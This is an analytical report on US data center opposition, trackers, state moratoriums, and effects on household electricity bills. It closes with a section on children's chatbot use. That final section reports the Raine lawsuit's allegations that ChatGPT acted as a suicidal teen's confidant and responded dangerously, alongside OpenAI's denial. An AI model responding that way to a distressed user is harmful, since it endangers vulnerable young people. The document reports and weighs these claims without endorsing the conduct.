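TechSpot also reported that the projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. That share can't be applied to all data centers, because a tracker that looks for disputes will mostly find disputed projects. Heatmap's review of 2025 used a broader list, in which opponents were contesting at least 99 of 770 planned projects, or about 13%. About 40% of projects that faced sustained opposition were eventually canceled. By October 2026, Heatmap put the canceled share at about half of the projects that had met a local backlash during the year.

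Data Center Watch and Heatmap both sell information about the risk they measure, so large totals are good advertising for them. This is a reason to prefer counts that outsiders can check project by project, though it isn't evidence that either one exaggerates.

### Why the dollar totals mislead

The dollar figures are unstable. The average project value in the table falls by about half between 2025 and early 2026, probably because a few enormous projects dominated the 2025 total rather than because data centers shrank. Introl's *The $64 Billion Backlash*, a vendor's blog post, attributes $98 billion to 20 projects in the second quarter of 2025. If the annual total includes all of them, the other 28 projects that year averaged about $2.1 billion, not far above the average for early 2026.

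The values come from developers' announcements, which can change. The reported cost of the Saline campus more than doubled between 2025 and May 2026, so a tracker's figure for a site can depend on when it was recorded. Heatmap considers its own figures an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

But some announced projects were never likely to be built. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, describe a five-gigawatt campus called Data City, part of which was supposed to open in 2026. They found no news of it since the announcement and no sign of construction in satellite images. If residents had fought a project like that, a tracker could have recorded billions of dollars in losses when it was canceled.

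Delayed projects account for much of the dollar value in Data Center Watch's totals. In its first report, which covered the period through March 2025, $18 billion in projects were blocked and $46 billion were delayed, according to Introl. A delayed project may still open, and even a refusal isn't always final, as Saline Township found.

It is also hard to tell why a project stopped. In Wake County, North Carolina, Natelli Investments withdrew its applications for a 250-megawatt data center. The developer cited changes to the zoning ordinance, but residents had also protested and petitioned against the project, Rogelberg reported.

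An Oracle campus in New Mexico is harder to classify. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect it to get its first power in 2029, although Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. State regulators found that one of its two planned gas plants could emit up to 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, about twice the threshold for stricter rules, a threshold that also matters in Southaven. The State Land Office then refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land. Organized opponents slowed each step, and regulators cited about 7,155 public comments when they ordered a hearing. A tracker that lists the campus as delayed by opposition overstates the opponents' role, but omitting it would ignore their part in the delay.

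According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, developers increasingly withdraw projects before a vote they expect to lose, then move to a friendlier county or file a modified design. The first community still stops the original project, but the country may end up with the same number of data centers.

Better tracking probably explains part of the growth since 2023. Local papers now cover these disputes closely, and the trackers have had time to improve their searches. But better tracking is unlikely to explain all of the growth, because Heatmap's count quadrupled in a single year and 21 of the 25 cancellations in 2025 came in the second half of the year.

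Two trackers have published totals for the third quarter of 2026, and the gap between them is the best measure of the uncertainty. Heatmap found about $130 billion in canceled investment, roughly twice Relae's $64 billion, though both were trying to measure projects that ended because of local opposition. With a gap that large, the trackers can't show whether losses rose by 20% or 30%.

The same figures also appear with different meanings. Heatmap's $130 billion happens to match Data Center Watch's total for the first quarter. *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), an August alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, attributes $64 billion in blocked or delayed projects to local bans and restrictions. That is probably Data Center Watch's old total through March 2025, and it is unrelated to Relae's figure. The summary above Johnson's article gives the value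 of projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 as $271 million, which must be an error for $271 billion.

Electrical capacity is a better measure than money, although developers can exaggerate both. Gizmodo reported that the 25 projects canceled in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts, an average of about 190 megawatts each.

### How many opposition groups there are

Data Center Watch counted 396 opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 in 49 states at the end of March 2026. Fortune reported 188 in May, less than half the December count, so its figure is probably out of date or based on a narrower definition.

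By the second quarter, Data Center Watch listed 843 groups, only 10 more than in March. Organizing that added more than 400 groups in one winter would be unlikely to stop so suddenly, which suggests that a wider search produced some of the earlier jump. Groups may also disband when their fight ends, which would offset new ones in the total. At least some of the growth was real, since most of the Facebook groups researchers had found by April were less than six months old.

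Petition totals are even easier to misread. According to TechSpot, one Change.org petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter, over a third of the signatures Data Center Watch counted on the site.

### The construction that continued

The largest technology companies have kept raising their spending. Heatmap put it at more than $800 billion for 2026, up from the $725 billion reported in the spring. It also suggested that cancellations may be taking "a meaningful bite" out of the boom. The $260 billion in canceled projects isn't comparable to the companies' spending, because it includes money that developers might have spent over several years, while the companies' budgets are for one year.

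Data center capacity in the main US markets reached 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, according to the real estate firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026). Only 1.4% of it was vacant, so companies were taking space about as fast as developers could supply it.

Dylan Patel's firm SemiAnalysis argues that opposition has barely affected the data centers due to open soon. Knuhtsen and colleagues at the firm say it can take more than four years to get from buying land to opening a data center. They consider a project likely to succeed once it has at least two of three things: secured land, a power source and approved permits. Most canceled projects were far from that point and had no equipment on order. Over six months, the firm's forecast for the data centers that the largest technology companies build for themselves in North America changed by only about 1%.

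SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts to technology companies and investors, and scorns its competitors. But it also advertises its record of spotting delays early, so it has some incentive to find them. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) supports SemiAnalysis's main point. It found that cancellations usually come during land purchases, zoning or planning, and that nobody had yet invested in physical infrastructure in the early 2026 cases it examined.

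The argument is much weaker for later years. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, estimated on 1 November that 33.8 gigawatts would open in the top 20 states in 2027, with about three-quarters already under construction. They forecast another 62.2 gigawatts nationally for 2028, most of which builders had not started. A project that loses its zoning vote in 2026 would not have opened that year anyway, but it might have opened in 2028. Today's cancellations could therefore have a considerable effect that does not appear in construction figures for some time.

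### Delays caused by power and equipment shortages

Many data centers are late for reasons largely unrelated to local opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cited an estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could be delayed. Up to 11 gigawatts of that capacity showed no sign of construction, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months. The causes included power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and opposition.

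In July the energy data firm Currence estimated that 30% to 50% of large-scale data center capacity due in 2026 would be late (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*). Currence also found about 11 gigawatts of capacity with no visible construction. These figures are so close to the first estimate that the two may share data, so they add little support to it.

Knuhtsen and colleagues think such estimates are badly wrong. They say Sightline's figure of about five gigawatts under construction in the US is too low, because the two largest technology companies alone are building more than that. In their view, most of the supposedly late capacity never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026, and the delays appear mostly because the estimates took press releases at face value.

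The shortages of grid connections and electrical equipment are undisputed. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of seven to ten years for a grid connection in several metropolitan areas. Some major manufacturers have sold out their main lines of electrical equipment for three to four years, and one component of large transformers takes three to five years to arrive. The developer of a New Jersey data center promised the first 50 megawatts in four months. Suppliers delivered late, installation took longer than planned, and the work took 10 or 11 months by the firm's estimate.

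### Local moratoriums

Local governments usually adopt moratoriums to gain time to write rules on matters such as noise, water use and distance from homes. Many now come before any developer has applied. The table lists some adopted in 2026, as described by Uptime Institute and Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

| Place | Adopted | Length | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterey Park, California | Early February | 45 days | A proposed hyperscale data center |
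| New Orleans, Louisiana | By mid-February | One year | A proposed "solar-powered AI data center" |
| Muhlenberg Township, Ohio | By mid-February | One year | A proposed campus with its own power supply |
| Superior, Wisconsin | 16 June | One year | A $2 billion Google proposal in a neighboring Minnesota city |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 30 June | 18 months | No specific project |
| Harpersville, Alabama | 3 August | Six months | Developers' interest in neighboring communities |
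| Independence County, Arkansas | 10 August | Through 2031 | Limited water supply, with no specific project |

McGuireWoods counted more than 100 local data center bans or restrictions by August, while SemiAnalysis counted more than 300 local moratoriums by October, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Growth over those two months may explain some of the difference, but the firms probably also searched differently.

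Most of these moratoriums seem to have had little effect on construction so far. Developers plan about 21 gigawatts of data center capacity in places with moratoriums, but SemiAnalysis expects the moratoriums to delay only three projects, with a combined 2.3 gigawatts. The other projects are unaffected because the moratorium doesn't cover their site or the permit they need, or because it will end before it can delay them.

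The areas affected have become more important to the industry, though. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed moratoriums because they were overwhelmingly in places that didn't matter to the industry. Four months later, the same firm found 21 gigawatts of planned capacity in places with moratoriums. More of those projects will be at risk if councils renew their moratoriums or replace them with permanent bans. In November, voters approved further local bans.

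### Maine's near miss

By June, lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, according to a legislative association's count cited by the North Dakota Legislature (2026). Maine's legislature passed a temporary halt on large data centers that would have been the first statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. She broadly supported the idea but objected that the bill didn't exempt a data center planned for the town of Jay, on the site of a mill that closed in 2023, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*.

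Both chambers of Maine's legislature passed the data center moratorium bill (McGuireWoods, *Maine’s Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry*, 2026), but a veto stopped it. Data Center Watch's description of Maine as having come "within one House vote" of a ban is misleading if it suggests that the bill failed to pass.

Maine's ban would have had little effect on the national supply of computing power. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the state's planned data center capacity at less than five megawatts, a tiny fraction of what one hyperscale data center uses, though their figure probably leaves out early proposals.

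### New York's statewide moratorium

On 4 June, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium when its legislature passed a one-year halt on state permits for data centers with a peak demand above 20 megawatts. Lawmakers had earlier proposed a three-year halt. The state's environmental agency would have to prepare a statewide study before the halt ended.

Governor Kathy Hochul's moratorium began in mid-July, according to *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide* (Zafar, 2026). McGuireWoods says it covers hyperscale data centers. It is unclear whether the final terms kept the bill's 20-megawatt threshold, which would also cover many smaller facilities.

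### The pause in Texas

By April, Texas's main grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 gigawatts of power, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Data centers accounted for over 87% of that. The state's record demand is about 85 gigawatts, so most of the projects behind these requests won't be built.

The Texas agriculture commissioner called for a moratorium in May. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state utility commission to audit every data center seeking a grid connection, and halted approvals until the audits were complete, according to Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*. The order had no fixed end date. It could delay about 300 large data centers but didn't cover many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

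On 21 September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*), but the state kept issuing some approvals. The watchdog groups FracTracker and Public Citizen found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott ordered a moratorium (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*).

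Barkin and colleagues called a prolonged permit freeze in Texas the biggest risk to construction nationally. That risk has since receded. Regulators stopped reviewing environmental permits for about eight weeks but had resumed by 18 November, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). It is unclear whether the halt on grid connections is still in force. The state's governor-elect has promised to stop or pause construction, according to Stock and Thornton's *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* (2026).

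### South Carolina and other proposals

South Carolina lawmakers proposed freezing permits for new data centers until the state adopts comprehensive oversight rules, according to NationofChange's *States introduce temporary moratoriums, strict conditional restrictions pausing new construction* (2026). The freeze could last as long as lawmakers disagreed about the rules. It is unclear whether the proposal has advanced since May.

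Other states' proposals vary in scope. A Georgia bill would have barred cities and counties from issuing construction permits until March 2027, while a Michigan resolution called only for a pause in state incentives, according to Carrier Management (2026). Oklahoma's failed bill would have stopped new data centers until November 2029.

South Dakota's legislature rejected a statewide moratorium on data centers but passed a law that prevents the state from limiting local governments' authority to regulate or ban them, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

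## Whether data centers raise household electricity bills

The Journal's text in To Vima refers to "energy-price jumps exacerbated by the spread of data centers". This claim is well supported in the mid-Atlantic states and parts of the Midwest, where data centers have added billions of dollars to the cost of keeping enough power plants available. Elsewhere, their effect on household bills looks small so far, and other causes matter more. The effects forecast for 2028 and 2030 are larger, but they depend on how many planned data centers open. The technology companies have promised to pay for the power and power lines they need, which would protect households from some of these costs but not from every rise in market prices.

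### The four parts of a bill

The first part of a household's bill is generation, the cost of producing the electricity. In many states, utilities buy power from competing plants on a wholesale market and resell it to households. Elsewhere, the utility owns most of the plants and recovers their cost through rates approved by the state utility commission. Grid operators run the cheapest plants first, so supplying a large new customer requires running a more expensive plant as well. On a wholesale market, the most expensive plant in use generally sets the price for all of them, so every buyer pays more, including people who use no more electricity than before.

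The second part is capacity, a payment to power plants for being available when demand peaks. A data center draws power day and night, including at the peak, so the grid needs more plants in reserve. If there are too few plants, the price of capacity rises for everyone.

The transmission charge, the third part of the bill, covers high-voltage lines. A large data center may need new lines and substations, and utilities have traditionally spread such costs across all their customers, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Lorraine McAvoy, who objected to the Wake County project in North Carolina before its developer withdrew it, said the cost "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility", Rogelberg reported. A data center can also fill up existing lines, so costly plants nearby have to run instead of cheaper ones farther away.

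The last part is the local network of poles, wires and transformers. Data centers often affect this part least, because the largest ones can connect directly to high-voltage lines.

Much of the cost of power plants and wires stays the same however much electricity the utility sells, so a new customer who pays a share of it leaves less for everyone else to pay. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, explains that this is most likely to help other customers where the grid has spare capacity. Where a data center needs a lot of new equipment, the added cost can be larger than the benefit.

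### A worked example

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours of electricity. Its fixed costs average $100 per megawatt-hour. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year, about the American average, pays $1,000 toward fixed costs, plus the cost of fuel. A data center then starts buying 2 million megawatt-hours a year.

| Case | Fixed costs that all customers share | Sales (megawatt-hours) | Average per megawatt-hour | Household's share per year |
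|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1 billion | 10 million | $100 | $1,000 |
| No new plant or lines needed | $1 billion | 12 million | $83.33 | $833 |
| $300 million a year of new costs, shared by all | $1.3 billion | 12 million | $108.33 | $1,083 |
| The data center pays the $300 million itself | $1 billion | 12 million | $83.33 | $833 |
| The data center closes and others pay for its equipment | $1.3 billion | 10 million | $130 | $1,300 |

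If the utility shares the costs among all customers, the household is better off as long as the new costs stay below $200 million a year. At exactly $200 million, the average is $1.2 billion divided by 12 million, or $100, the same as before.

In the fourth case, the data center pays all of the new costs plus its share of the old ones, about $233 per megawatt-hour in total. If it paid only for the new equipment, other customers would still pay $100 each. They would be protected from the new costs but gain nothing from the extra sales.

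The example leaves out the wholesale market. If the data center's demand also raised the wholesale price by about $17 per megawatt-hour, the increase would cancel the household's gain in the second or fourth case.

### How much prices have risen

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, uses utilities' revenue divided by their sales as a proxy for retail rates, which it does not collect directly, according to its *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). By this measure, the average price across all customer types was 14.36 cents per kilowatt-hour in February 2026, up 9% from a year earlier. It rose by 26.3% in Virginia, 21.9% in Ohio and 19.5% in Pennsylvania, Facilities Dive (2026) reported. The average residential price rose more slowly, by 7.4% to 17.65 cents, according to the energy training company EUCI.

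A single winter month can be unusual, and the increase looks much smaller over a longer period. *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), the latest update from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), tracks retail prices and their causes in each state through 2025. After inflation, the average price rose 2.6% in 2025 but was only 3% higher than in 2019, Utility Dive (2026) reported.

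Household electricity rates have risen faster than the average across all customers. Before adjusting for inflation, residential rates have risen 33% since 2019, compared with 26% for commercial customers and 27% for industrial ones. Data centers usually count as commercial customers, who pay less per kilowatt-hour than households. As data centers buy a larger share of the country's electricity, they lower the overall average even if no household's rate changes.

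Electricity prices have generally not risen most where demand grew fastest, as they should have if data centers were the main reason for higher prices nationally. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consulting firm E3, points to large rate increases where demand fell. It adds that LBNL found similar results except in the region that the grid operator PJM serves. Rate increases where demand fell are consistent with the worked example, since a utility that sells less electricity has to recover its fixed costs from fewer sales. But developers look for places where they can connect quickly, which often have spare capacity. Some of those places might have had smaller price increases even without the data centers.

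E3 also cites a Georgia Tech working paper on retail rates in some US counties after their first data center arrived. Rates rose slightly on average. This is more direct evidence about bills than a comparison of whole states, but a county's first data center may have much less effect than a large cluster.

### The exception: PJM

PJM Interconnection runs the grid and wholesale market in all or part of 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, D.C. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the country's densest concentration of data centers. PJM buys capacity at auction, normally three years in advance, based on forecast demand, so a planned data center can raise the price before it is built.

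Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimated the effect of data centers by comparing auction scenarios with and without them, according to RTO Insider. It called data center growth "the primary reason" for the tight supply and high prices, Utility Dive reported. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the $63.6 billion in costs over the last four auctions.

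| Year the auction covered | Total cost | Amount due to data centers | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% | RTO Insider |
| 2026/27 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% | Utility Dive |
| 2027/28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% | Utility Dive |
| 2028/29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% | Utility Dive |

The amount attributable to data centers has fallen, but the capacity shortage has grown. PJM missed its reserve capacity target by about 210 megawatts in the auction for 2026/27 and by about 6,520 megawatts in the next one, according to Utility Dive (2026).

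Customers have yet to pay more than half of the $29.4 billion. Each auction year begins on 1 June, so by December 2026 they had paid for the first year and about half of the second. Of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28, about $6.2 billion was for data centers not yet built, Utility Dive reported. If developers cancel some of those projects, households will have paid for capacity that the grid didn't need.

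The monitor's method probably overstates the effect somewhat. Without the expected demand from data centers, capacity prices would have been lower, and some owners might have closed old plants that they have kept open. Those closures would have pushed prices back up. Still, the effect is so large that this is unlikely to change the conclusion.

In the first seven months of 2026, data centers added $10.48, or 9% of the total, to the wholesale price of each megawatt-hour in PJM through the capacity market alone, Utility Dive (2026) reported. If utilities passed this on evenly, a household using 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $105 more, or $9 a month. PJM estimated that the auction for 2026/27 would raise some customers' bills by 1.5% to 5%, according to Energy Central. That estimate covers only the increase from one auction, which came on top of earlier increases.

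Data centers don't explain all of the recent rise in PJM's total wholesale power cost, which increased by about $37 per megawatt-hour, from $79.57 in the first seven months of 2025 to $116.53 in the same months of 2026. Even if the entire $10.48 that the monitor attributes to data centers were new since the year before, it would account for only 28% of the increase. Data centers also raise energy prices and transmission costs, which the monitor's figure leaves out, so their full share could be larger.

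### Estimates for the whole country

Kay and colleagues have made the most detailed national estimate of how data centers have already affected wholesale prices. They built a model of nearly every large US power plant that burns fuel, using records of hourly output, fuel costs and outages from 2021 to 2025. For each hour, the model meets demand in each region with the cheapest plants available. They then ran the model again without the data centers' demand.

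The economists found that existing data centers had raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average. The range is wide because nobody publishes what share of their maximum power data centers use, so the economists tested several assumptions. The increase was largest in the region that covers Virginia and the Carolinas, at about $5 per megawatt-hour, or more than 10%, under middle assumptions. In Texas, which has the second-largest concentration of data centers, the increase was under $1, probably because the state has built new power plants faster than any other.

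Household bills rise by a smaller percentage than wholesale prices because energy makes up only about half of the retail price. Kay and colleagues therefore assume that a 10% wholesale increase eventually raises retail prices by about 5%. On that basis, data centers have so far added 1% to 3% to the average household's rates. At February's residential price, that is roughly $18 to $53 a year for a household using 10 megawatt-hours.

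This estimate covers only the cost of running plants. It leaves out the cost of new power lines and capacity payments, which are the main problem in PJM, as well as any savings from spreading fixed costs over more sales. The model assumes that power flows between regions would have been the same without data centers, so the regional figures are less certain than the national one.

Congestion on power lines seems to add a little more. In a 2026 study described by the National Center for Energy Analytics, Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California examined wholesale prices where data centers connect to the grid. The congestion part of the local price rose by $2.30 per megawatt-hour in the year after the first data center opened, and by an average of $1.45 across all openings. These increases are local, so a utility that buys power at many points would pass on less to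 each household.

### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

The most widely reported forecast is that data centers will raise electricity costs by 6% to 29% nationally by 2030. Researchers at North Carolina State University, Carnegie Mellon and other institutions published it in *Environmental Research Letters* in May 2026. Their model finds the cheapest way to build and run power plants in 26 regions while meeting demand and obeying existing laws. They compared a future in which data centers and cryptocurrency mining keep growing with one in which data centers don't. In some regions, the projected increase was as high as 57%.

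These percentages are for wholesale prices, as Rogelberg correctly said, although NC State titled its announcement *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills* (2026). If energy makes up half of the retail price, bills would rise by roughly 3% to 15%.

| Forecast | Year | What rises | Increase | Rough effect on retail prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues, moderate growth | 2028 | Wholesale prices | About 20% | 10% |
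| Kay and colleagues, all planned data centers running at full power | 2028 | Wholesale prices | About 50% | 25% |
| NC State | 2030 | Wholesale prices | 6% to 29% | 3% to 15% |

The second forecast is an upper limit that Kay and colleagues consider highly implausible. For their moderate scenarios, they assumed that 40% of the announced new capacity would not open or would make its own power. They also found that prices would rise more if builders completed fewer solar and wind farms than planned.

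Kay and colleagues criticize an earlier version of the other forecast for assuming a fixed rate of growth in data center demand instead of tracking individual sites. That version, which Axios covered in *Data centers will cause higher electricity prices, study finds* (2025), predicted increases of 8% nationally and up to 25% in northern Virginia. Kay and colleagues' own model takes the supply of power plants as given, which is reasonable through 2028 but would be less so for 2030, by which time high prices should have encouraged more construction.

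The consulting firm ICF forecast that growing electricity demand could raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030, according to *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak, 2026). This is a forecast of bills, but it isn't comparable with the others because it covers growing demand from factories, electric cars and heat pumps as well as data centers.

All of these forecasts depend on where companies build. The NC State researchers found that spreading data centers more evenly across the country would reduce the worst regional increases but hardly change the national average. Local opposition could have a similar effect if it pushes developers out of crowded areas such as northern Virginia.

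### Other reasons bills are rising

Natural gas plants produce about 40% of US electricity, according to the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), and they often set the wholesale price. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, gas prices rose sharply and pushed up electricity prices. Kay and colleagues found that data centers also had their largest effect on wholesale prices in summer 2022, adding $1 to $5 per megawatt-hour, because the extra power they needed came from plants burning costly gas. This overlap makes it hard to divide a price increase between fuel and data centers. Fuel is a weaker explanation for 2026, since the EIA expects the average gas price to be slightly lower than in 2025. A short winter spike can still raise bills.

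Storms and wildfires add to the cost of power lines. After a hurricane, a utility usually charges its customers for repairs over several years. California utilities have spent heavily on burying lines, clearing trees and paying for fire damage. Californians pay some of the highest electricity prices in the country, but Kay and colleagues estimate that data centers added less than $0.75 per megawatt-hour to wholesale prices in most of the state, even under their highest assumptions.

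Much of the grid is also old. JPMorgan Chase expects more than $1 trillion of investment in it over the next decade, Rogelberg reported. Utilities would have to replace worn-out poles and transformers even if nobody built another data center. A new line can both replace old equipment and supply data centers, so a utility has some freedom to decide how much of the cost to assign to data centers.

### Special tariffs and minimum payments

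A utility's tariff is its official list of prices and terms for one type of customer. Many states now have special tariffs for very large users. These tariffs typically require a long contract, a financial guarantee and a minimum payment, which the customer owes even if it uses less power than it reserved.

Minimum payments address the last case in the worked example, in which a data center closes and leaves its neighbors paying $130 per megawatt-hour. They work only while the customer can pay, so the guarantee behind them matters as much as the price. In the Saline contracts, Michigan's regulators went further and made the utility responsible for any costs it can't recover from the data center's owner.

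A tariff can also make data centers pay for the lines and substations built for them, but it can't easily protect households from higher wholesale prices, which depend on total demand in the regional market. Data centers in Virginia could still raise capacity prices in Ohio, even if Ohio had a well-designed tariff.

Even if data centers pay their full share, households may not benefit. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, argues that some utilities calculate their rates from up-to-date costs but old, lower sales figures. In Burgess's example, a utility that kept charging $100 per megawatt-hour after its sales rose to 12 million megawatt-hours would collect $1.2 billion to cover fixed costs of $1 billion. Regulators can prevent this by requiring utilities to use current sales figures.

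Most of these tariffs are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on bills. A good test would compare households' rates before and after large data centers open, in states with and without such tariffs.

On 16 September 2026 the US House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aims to keep the costs of data centers off other customers' bills. The vote was 417 to 3, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026). The center, a technology policy think tank, supports making users of 100 megawatts or more pay for grid upgrades but objects to singling out data centers. Its objection is reasonable, since a factory with the same demand would need the same power lines.

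The bill's practical effect may be modest. According to *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026), analysts at ClearView Energy Partners said it would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing. They also thought the Senate was unlikely to pass it before the November elections. It is unclear whether the Senate has taken it up since.

### On-site power

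A data center that produces all its own electricity adds no demand to the grid, so it should have little direct effect on its neighbors' bills. It also doesn't help pay the grid's fixed costs, so its neighbors miss the savings they might have had from sharing those costs. If it keeps a grid connection as a backup, the utility may still have to hold capacity ready for it, and a fair tariff would charge the data center for that.

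On-site plants also compete with utilities for gas and turbines. Even if they keep household bills down, they can pollute the air residents breathe, as xAI's opponents in Southaven allege. Kay and colleagues note that on-site generators often pollute more than plants on the grid.

### The technology companies' promise

On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. The White House presented the pledge as protection from price increases "now and in the long run" (*President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026).

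Three of its five commitments concern bills. The companies agreed to build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centers and pay its full cost. They also agreed to pay for the power lines and other grid upgrades the data centers need, and to negotiate separate rates under which they pay for power and equipment reserved for them even if they don't use it. The other two commitments concern local jobs and helping the grid in emergencies, for example by making backup generators available during shortages.

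If the companies keep these promises, households should avoid the worst cases in the worked example. The promise to add new supply matters most because only it could limit the rise in market prices. Its value depends on timing, since a data center that opens two years before its new power plant will compete with everyone else for existing supply during those two years.

In July the White House announced that more than 200 other utilities, developers, cooperatives and states had joined the pledge (White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026)). The pledge's website now lists more than 300 organizations that together deliver about 80% of the power that American homes and businesses use (White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*). That figure reflects the size of the utilities that signed and doesn't mean that 80% of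 customers have new legal protection.

The pledge is voluntary, and Boak wrote that it was unclear whether consumers would see real savings. The White House acknowledges that skeptics, including The Wall Street Journal, doubted that anyone could enforce it, because state regulators, buyers and sellers all affect electricity prices. It replies that all these groups have now made commitments. Those commitments make cooperation more likely, but a household still can't take a company to its utility commission for breaking the pledge. The promises become enforceable only when regulators write them into tariffs and contracts.

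Bowring told Utility Dive that a company can't keep its promise under PJM's current rules, even if it wants to, because data centers and households buy capacity in the same auction and pay the same price. He proposes that data centers contract for their own power plants. For those that can't, PJM would hold a separate auction and buy capacity under 15-year contracts. Households would then no longer pay for mistakes in forecasting data center demand.

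PJM's board was working on a narrower plan, a one-time auction to fill the shortage. Its staff proposed buying about 6.8 gigawatts, and the board hoped to hold the auction in September 2026. It is unclear whether the auction took place.

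## Parents' fears about chatbots and schools

The Journal reported that parents fear AI undermines education and harms children's mental health. Researchers know more about the effects on learning. In experiments, students who let a chatbot do their work learned less, while some who used one as a tutor learned more. Families blame chatbots for several deaths, and young people who turn to AI when distressed report worse mental health than others, but no study yet shows how often chatbots cause such harm.

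### How children use chatbots

Two large surveys came out in October 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes one in which Common Sense Media, an online safety advocacy group, questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but 36% of 9-year-olds had used one, as had 73% of 13-year-olds. Nearly half of teenagers used AI at least weekly.

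The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students in the same age range and found that 90% had used a chatbot, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Common Sense's figure was lower, at 65%, probably partly because it asked only about AI use in free time, which excludes schoolwork.

Nearly two-thirds of the JED students used chatbots both for schoolwork and for companionship or help when they felt stressed, lonely or anxious. The two uses can overlap. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, has ChatGPT and Google's Gemini write practice questions. Before a chemistry test he was scared of failing, he also kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK.

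Estimates of emotional use depend heavily on the question asked. Researchers at RAND and Harvard found that 13.1% of young Americans, about 5.4 million people, had used AI for mental health advice, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). That is far below the JED figure, but asking for mental health advice is much narrower than looking for company or comfort.

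Some companies sell "companion" chatbots, which play a friend, partner or fictional character, but most teenagers who want company seem to use ordinary chatbots. In a British survey that JCOTS cites, 79% of teenage AI users had used a companion, but their preferred companion was ChatGPT. A law that covers only companion products would therefore miss most of the conversations that worry parents.

Few young people seem intensely attached to chatbots. Only 11% of teenage users told Common Sense they enjoyed AI "a lot", and 4% of those surveyed named ChatGPT as the platform they couldn't live without. Such attachment could still affect many children, because tens of millions have access.

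### The Raine and Habib lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful. They allege that ChatGPT became his "confidant and therapist", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They also say that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material and could have stopped the dangerous conversations too, but chose not to.

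OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said the chatbot had directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides' accounts could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend help many times and still respond dangerously at other times, and someone already at risk may be more easily harmed. A jury would need to see the whole chat history, since each side has reason to quote selectively.

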